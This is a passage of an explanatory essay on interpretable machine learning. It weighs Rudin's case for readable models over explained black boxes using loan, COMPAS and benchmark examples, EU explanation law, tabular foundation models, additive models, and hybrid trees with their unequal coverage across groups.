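With three inputs, the chance would be 3 per cent. Rudin reports that typing errors have sometimes decided bail outcomes. The risk of such errors is a good argument for short models, but not specifically for readable ones, since a secret formula with three inputs would be just as safe from them. Publishing the formula also helps, because defendants then know which entries to check.

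A partial explanation is enough for some purposes, however, as with the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow. Similarly, a neural network for reading X-rays learned to rely on the word "portable", which was printed on some images and indicated only the type of machine used. Rudin grants that even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed this.

A refused applicant may want only a counterfactual, such as "with $5,000 less debt, you would have qualified". Rudin replies that the most useful counterfactual is the one that applicant can most easily act on. The lender doesn't know whether this person would find it easier to save money or get a better-paid job, and the answer may change once the person tries. A lender who picks one counterfactual from a tree has the same problem, but if the tree is published, applicants can look through all the options themselves.

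People therefore need a model's real reasons most when they want to contest a decision or combine a prediction with other information. Even then, a readable model may not be enough. In the apartment-price experiments, people who could see the formula were worse at correcting its mistakes, so a judge who knows what COMPAS omits might still fail to adjust for it.

Legal duties to explain automated decisions don't go as far as Rudin would like. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. In 2019 Rudin objected that it was unclear whether an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. The EU's Court of Justice partly settled this in February 2025, in a case about an Austrian customer who was refused a phone contract after an automated credit check. It ruled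 that people are entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a formula alone is not enough. It also suggested that a company could explain how different personal data would have changed the result. A surrogate that misdescribes the decision would hardly meet this standard, but a counterfactual tested on the black box might. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems, but no general duty to use interpretable models.

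### Must an explanation be wrong?

Rudin writes that explanations "must be wrong", because one that matched the black box everywhere would make the black box unnecessary. This argument is sound for surrogates that are meant to cover every case, but it doesn't apply to every explanation of a single prediction. In the three-cell loan tree, "a missed payment is enough for default" is true for every possible applicant. It is still incomplete and could not replace the tree, because it gives no prediction for people without a missed payment.

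The same kind of statement could be true of a neural network. Finding such a statement is easy for a tree but computationally hard for several other kinds of model, and methods such as LIME and SHAP aren't guaranteed to find one. A more defensible premise is that the explanations people can usually get for a black box aren't guaranteed to be true.

An explanation can also match a model's outputs while misdescribing how it computes them. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model used race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race at all. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a linear approximation could give race a weight only to compensate for its poor fit. The features a surrogate uses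 are therefore weak evidence of which features the original uses. COMPAS could still be unfair, since a score can harm one group more than another without using race. Rudin suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

The practical question is how much accuracy the lender would lose by letting a small tree make the decisions instead.

### Rudin's evidence on accuracy

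Rudin compares COMPAS with a model from CORELS, a program that searches for the best short list of rules. The model predicts that a person will be arrested within two years in any of these cases:

- a man aged 18 to 20
- a person aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- a person with more than three prior offences

The list predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, the list and COMPAS were similarly accurate.

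This is strong evidence against paying for COMPAS, but weak evidence about complicated models in general. As she points out, experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and its documentation suggests that it would be interpretable if the company published it. The comparison is therefore between a public simple model and a secret one that may also be fairly simple. A better test would compare simple models with more flexible ones on the same kind of data. In *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026) used a neural network that correctly predicted whether someone would reoffend for 68.8 per cent of people in a similar dataset. Predicting "no" for everyone would be right for about 55 per cent. The network was still wrong about almost a third of people, so these records may not contain much more for a complicated model to find.

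The other main case is a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid. The team had free-text repair tickets, records of cables going back to the 1890s, and reports from a new manhole inspection programme. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. Rudin says the team gained much more by interpreting the results, correcting the data and building better features. The most accurate models they found were sparse and used those features. The lender improved the loan tree in much the same way, by rereading the files in cell A and adding income to the records.

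A black box might improve just as much if it had the better features, so the New York project supports using readable models during development more clearly than it supports using them for the final predictions. Rudin also accepts the reverse, in which analysts train a black box to see what accuracy is possible and then look for a readable model that reaches it.

### Why an accurate simple model might exist

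Rudin, Semenova and Parr have also developed a theoretical reason to expect that simple models can compete. Suppose a dataset has a large Rashomon set, meaning that many models predict it nearly as well as the best one. If those models' predictions also differ, some of the models will probably be close to simple functions, and some of those simple functions will also be in the set. Rudin presents this as a hypothesis and qualifies most of the steps with "probably".

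Random variation in outcomes makes the idea plausible. If a share p of a group defaulted, switching the group's prediction from "default" to "repay" adds 2p − 1 errors per person. Among the 300 loan applicants with high debt and no missed payment, 60 per cent defaulted, so switching their prediction adds only 60 errors. In cell C, where 95 per cent repaid, switching the prediction for 300 typical people would add 270. The closer the probability of an outcome is to 50 per cent, the more a simple model can disagree with the best model without losing much accuracy. Loan defaults and rearrests are often hard to predict, so the argument applies well to them.

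The argument fails if the outcome follows a complicated rule exactly. Suppose the outcome depends on whether the number of warning signs, out of ten, is odd or even, and all combinations are equally common. A tree with eight leaves can do no better than guessing, because it tests at most seven of the signs on the way to any leaf. Yet infinitely many neural networks get every case right. Doubling the incoming weights and constant of one unit in a ReLU network and halving its outgoing weights produces another network with the same predictions, so a large number of accurate models doesn't show that a simple one exists.

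Programs that list near-best trees can't confirm the argument by themselves, because they compare each tree with the best small tree, not with the best model of any kind. A black box could perform far better than all the listed trees, even if a trillion of them were within 15 per cent of the best small tree. Rudin acknowledges that finding an accurate simple model may take too much computation, even where one exists.

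### What the benchmarks show in 2026

The accuracy premise has to be tested by comparing models directly. Since Rudin wrote, tabular foundation models have appeared as a new kind of competitor. These are neural networks trained in advance on many tables, often artificial ones. An analyst gives the model labelled records and new cases, and it predicts the new cases' outcomes without further training. The best-known line is TabPFN. According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the September version has 220 million parameters and can handle a million rows.

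TabArena, a public benchmark, compares methods on 51 datasets. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) includes its full October ranking of 99 methods. The table below gives two measures. Elo, a rating system from chess, reflects how often a method beats the others. It is scaled so that a random forest with default settings scores 1,000. Improvability is the average percentage by which the best method on each dataset would reduce a method's error.

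| Method | Type | Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Foundation model | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | Foundation model | 1,859 | 7.6% |
| XGBoost, tuned | Boosted trees | 1,336 | 18.1% |
| Explainable Boosting Machine, tuned | Additive model | 1,220 | 21.2% |
| Random forest, tuned | Averaged trees | 1,138 | 23.4% |
| Linear model, tuned | Weighted sum | 949 | 34.6% |

No single decision tree is among the 99 methods. The most accurate interpretable model in the table is the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature. By the usual Elo formula, XGBoost should beat it on about two datasets in three, and TabPFN-3.5 should beat it on about 39 in 40. If the best method's error on a dataset were 100, the improvability figures would imply errors of about 108 for TabPFN-3.5, 122 for XGBoost, 127 for the EBM and 153 for the linear model.

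The most accurate model on tabular data often leads by only a small margin. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports an average score of 0.854 for TabPFN and 0.828 for XGBoost across 49 classification datasets. *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.872 for an older TabPFN and 0.851 for random forests. The ranking can also change from one dataset to another. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports scores of 0.819 for XGBoost and 0.792 for TabPFN-3 on MIMIC, a collection of hospital records, but TabPFN-3 was ahead by 0.014 on a diabetes dataset.

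Prior Labs found that more conventional neural networks, once tuned, still did best on very large datasets, on cases later than the training data, and on groups absent from it. A lender always has to predict later cases, though TabPFN-3.5 matched the best methods at this on tables with up to 100,000 rows.

### One tree, hundreds of trees and additive models

The success of boosted trees does not show that a readable tree predicts well. XGBoost adds up the outputs of many trees, often hundreds, and their overlaid partitions have far more cells than any single tree. Suppose a lender adds up 100 trees with one split each, 50 on debt ratio and 50 on income, all at different thresholds. Together they divide the plane into 51 × 51 = 2,601 cells.

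This particular ensemble is still readable, but not as a list of cells. Each tree uses only one feature, so the lender can add up the 50 debt trees to get one curve for debt, and do the same for income. An EBM uses this idea. Its formula is

g(expected outcome) = β₀ + Σᵢ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where g is a fixed transformation, β₀ is a constant, each fᵢ is the curve for one feature, and the fᵢⱼ are surfaces for a few pairs of features that interact. Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, describe how the program learns it. It goes through the features in turn, fitting a shallow tree on one feature at a time to whatever errors remain, and repeats the cycle many times. It then averages the curves from several samples of the data.

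A reader can see from the debt curve exactly what debt adds to any applicant's score. But an EBM lacks localisation, so if the lender changes the curve between debt ratios of 0.3 and 0.4, the score changes for everyone in that range, whatever their payment record.

EBMs provide the best support for Rudin's accuracy premise. In figures from the software's own documentation, reproduced by Liyanage and Thayasivam, the EBM has an AUC of 0.928 and XGBoost 0.927 on census income data, and both have 0.981 on card fraud. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) reports similar results from an independent comparison on 24 real datasets, with averages of 0.9094 for LightGBM (another boosted-tree program) and 0.9080 for the EBM. Across a larger set of 40 datasets, however, the EBMs' complexity averaged 3,273 by the paper's own measure. The more compact rule-based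 models it proposes were 0.6 to 1.4 AUC points behind the leading methods.

Single trees usually lose more, by an amount that depends heavily on the data. *XNNTab* (2025) compares them with XGBoost on seven datasets, using macro F1, a score that gives every class equal weight. The trees scored lower on all seven, by 0.015 to 0.190, with a median gap of 0.042. These figures don't show how well a readable tree would do, because a tree can score well by having hundreds of leaves.

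The credit datasets that Schwartz and colleagues used are closer to the loan example, and a penalty on the number of leaves kept their trees small. On 1,000 German loan applicants, a tree classified about 73.7 per cent of the test cases correctly and a random forest about 74.7 per cent, a difference of three people in a test set of 300. On about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit from FICO, the American credit-scoring company, a tree reached 69.6 per cent and boosted trees 73.0 per cent. The small tree could test only whether a numerical feature was above or below its median, which probably reduced its accuracy. A 2018 competition also used FICO data, and asked entrants to build a black box and explain it. Rudin and her colleagues instead built an interpretable model, which was additive rather than a single tree, and won a prize. She reports that it performed as well as the black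 boxes.

No single type of interpretable model is best everywhere. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods, including EBMs and optimal sparse trees, on 216 datasets. It found no stable ranking for classification, and the usual measures of a dataset's complexity didn't help predict which method would do best. So an analyst who finds one small tree inaccurate has not shown that the problem needs a black box.

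On this evidence, additive models usually lose little accuracy compared with boosted trees. This is less true of small trees, and foundation models have widened the accuracy gap for both. Whether the gap matters depends on the decision. For a lender with 1,000 applicants, losing one percentage point of accuracy means misclassifying ten more people, and better income records might help more than a better algorithm.

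Rudin has proposed two policies that would deal with this case by case. The stricter one would forbid a black box in certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The weaker policy seems easier to justify, since it doesn't assume in advance whether an interpretable model can match the black box. It would also counteract the incentives she describes, which favour black boxes because a company can charge for a secret model much more easily than for three published rules.

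### Images and language

No readable partition of raw pixels or words can do what current vision and language models do. Even on handwritten digits, the annealed tree was less accurate than neural networks from the 1990s. Seet and colleagues attribute part of the problem to splits on single features, which prevent trees, including boosted ones, from outperforming neural networks on very large datasets with poorly defined features.

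Rudin agrees that sparsity makes no sense for pixels and argues that interpretability has to mean something else for images. Her example is a neural network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a picture, such as the head or throat, with parts of training pictures. It adds up the weighted similarities to reach its answer, so the comparisons are part of the computation. Such networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were built from. The comparisons are an improvement on a post-hoc explanation, but they don't make the whole model readable, because other layers determine how similar two throats are and nobody can read those layers as a short list of rules.

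### Trees that pass difficult cases to a black box

A lender doesn't have to choose one model for everyone. In a hybrid model, a tree makes the prediction in some of its leaves and passes the people in the others to a black box. Its coverage is the share of cases that the tree handles itself. Schwartz and colleagues train such trees to minimise

share of errors + λ × share of cases passed on

plus a penalty for each leaf. The constant λ is the price of leaving a case without a readable prediction. Once the tree is fixed, the program can decide leaf by leaf. It passes a leaf on if the black box's errors there, plus λ times the number of people, come to less than the tree's own errors.

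Suppose λ is 0.1 and the lender has a black box that also uses other records.

| Cell | People | Tree's errors | Black box's errors | Cost of passing on | Who predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 150 | 100 | 140 | Black box |
| B | 100 | 30 | 25 | 35 | Tree |
| C | 500 | 25 | 24 | 74 | Tree |

The hybrid makes 155 errors, compared with 205 for the tree alone and 149 for the black box alone, and its coverage is 60 per cent. In cells B and C, the tree's prediction is the actual decision, so fidelity is not a concern. Applicants in cell A can see that a debt ratio above 0.4 sent them to the black box, but not how the black box reached its decision. Cell A contains 400 of the 500 people for whom the tree predicted default, so most of the people who are most likely to ask for a reason no longer get one.

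On the FICO data, one of the hybrids that Schwartz and colleagues trained covered 82.4 per cent of applicants and was right 71.7 per cent of the time, which closed more than half of the accuracy gap between the small tree and the black box. Greater coverage reduced accuracy far more on a spam-detection dataset. The black box alone was right 94.7 per cent of the time, while hybrids that covered 31, 54 and 80 per cent of the emails had accuracies of 93.6, 90.9 and 83.0 per cent, respectively.

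They tried three ways of growing the trees. The simplest runs ordinary CART and then selects which leaves to pass to the black box. The other two, one of them an exact search, take the black box into account while building the tree. Across 15 real datasets, the methods' average scores differed by at most 0.6 percentage points. An elaborate search helps little if the black box is about equally accurate everywhere, because the program can then pass it whichever leaves the tree predicts badly. On artificial data where the black box was accurate in only half of the input space, the more elaborate methods did better. *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* (2026) develops a related kind of tree-based hybrid.

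Schwartz and colleagues also used a hybrid to identify 200 species of bird from photographs. A neural network first estimates 112 features that people can name, such as a black bill or a grey back. A tree with up to eight levels of tests then names the species or passes the photograph to a larger network. In one example, two kingfishers had the same results on the first four tests. The tree identified the one without a grey back as a green kingfisher and passed the other to the larger network, which correctly identified it as a belted kingfisher. At a coverage of 57 per cent, the hybrid was as accurate as an earlier model that used about 60,000 parameters to identify the species from the features. As with other trees built on learned features, people can read the path through the tree, but they can't read the network that estimated the features.

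### Unequal access to readable decisions

Coverage can differ between groups. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 loan applicants are under 30, and 300 of them have high debts, compared with 100 of the older applicants. The hybrid then gives a readable decision to 40 per cent of the younger applicants and 80 per cent of the older ones, although it never uses age.

In *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in hybrids that use short rules instead of trees. They trained thousands of models with each of four methods, on the COMPAS records and two sets of census data, and compared coverage by age, gender and race. Several gaps were close to 100 percentage points, which means the rules handled almost everyone in one group and almost nobody in another. The gaps were generally largest when the rules covered between a quarter and three-quarters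 of all cases. With one of the methods on the COMPAS records, coverage was generally lower for African-American defendants than for the other groups.

With lower coverage, the black box handles more people. It may be more accurate for them, but they have less chance to check or contest its decisions. If the lender's black box refuses someone in cell A, that person has to rely on a post-hoc explanation.

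The gap in coverage between groups is fairly easy to reduce. Jabbar Zare and colleagues changed two of the methods so that they rejected any set of rules whose coverage differed between groups by more than five percentage points in the training data. On new cases the gaps became much smaller, while accuracy changed little and the number of rules rose only slightly. In many settings the predictions also became more equal between groups.

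The constraint did not make individual assignments less arbitrary. Among hybrids with nearly the same accuracy, the same person often got a readable decision from some and a black-box decision from others, again mostly at moderate coverage. Two lenders could therefore use similarly accurate hybrids, yet only one might be able to show a given applicant the rule behind its decision.
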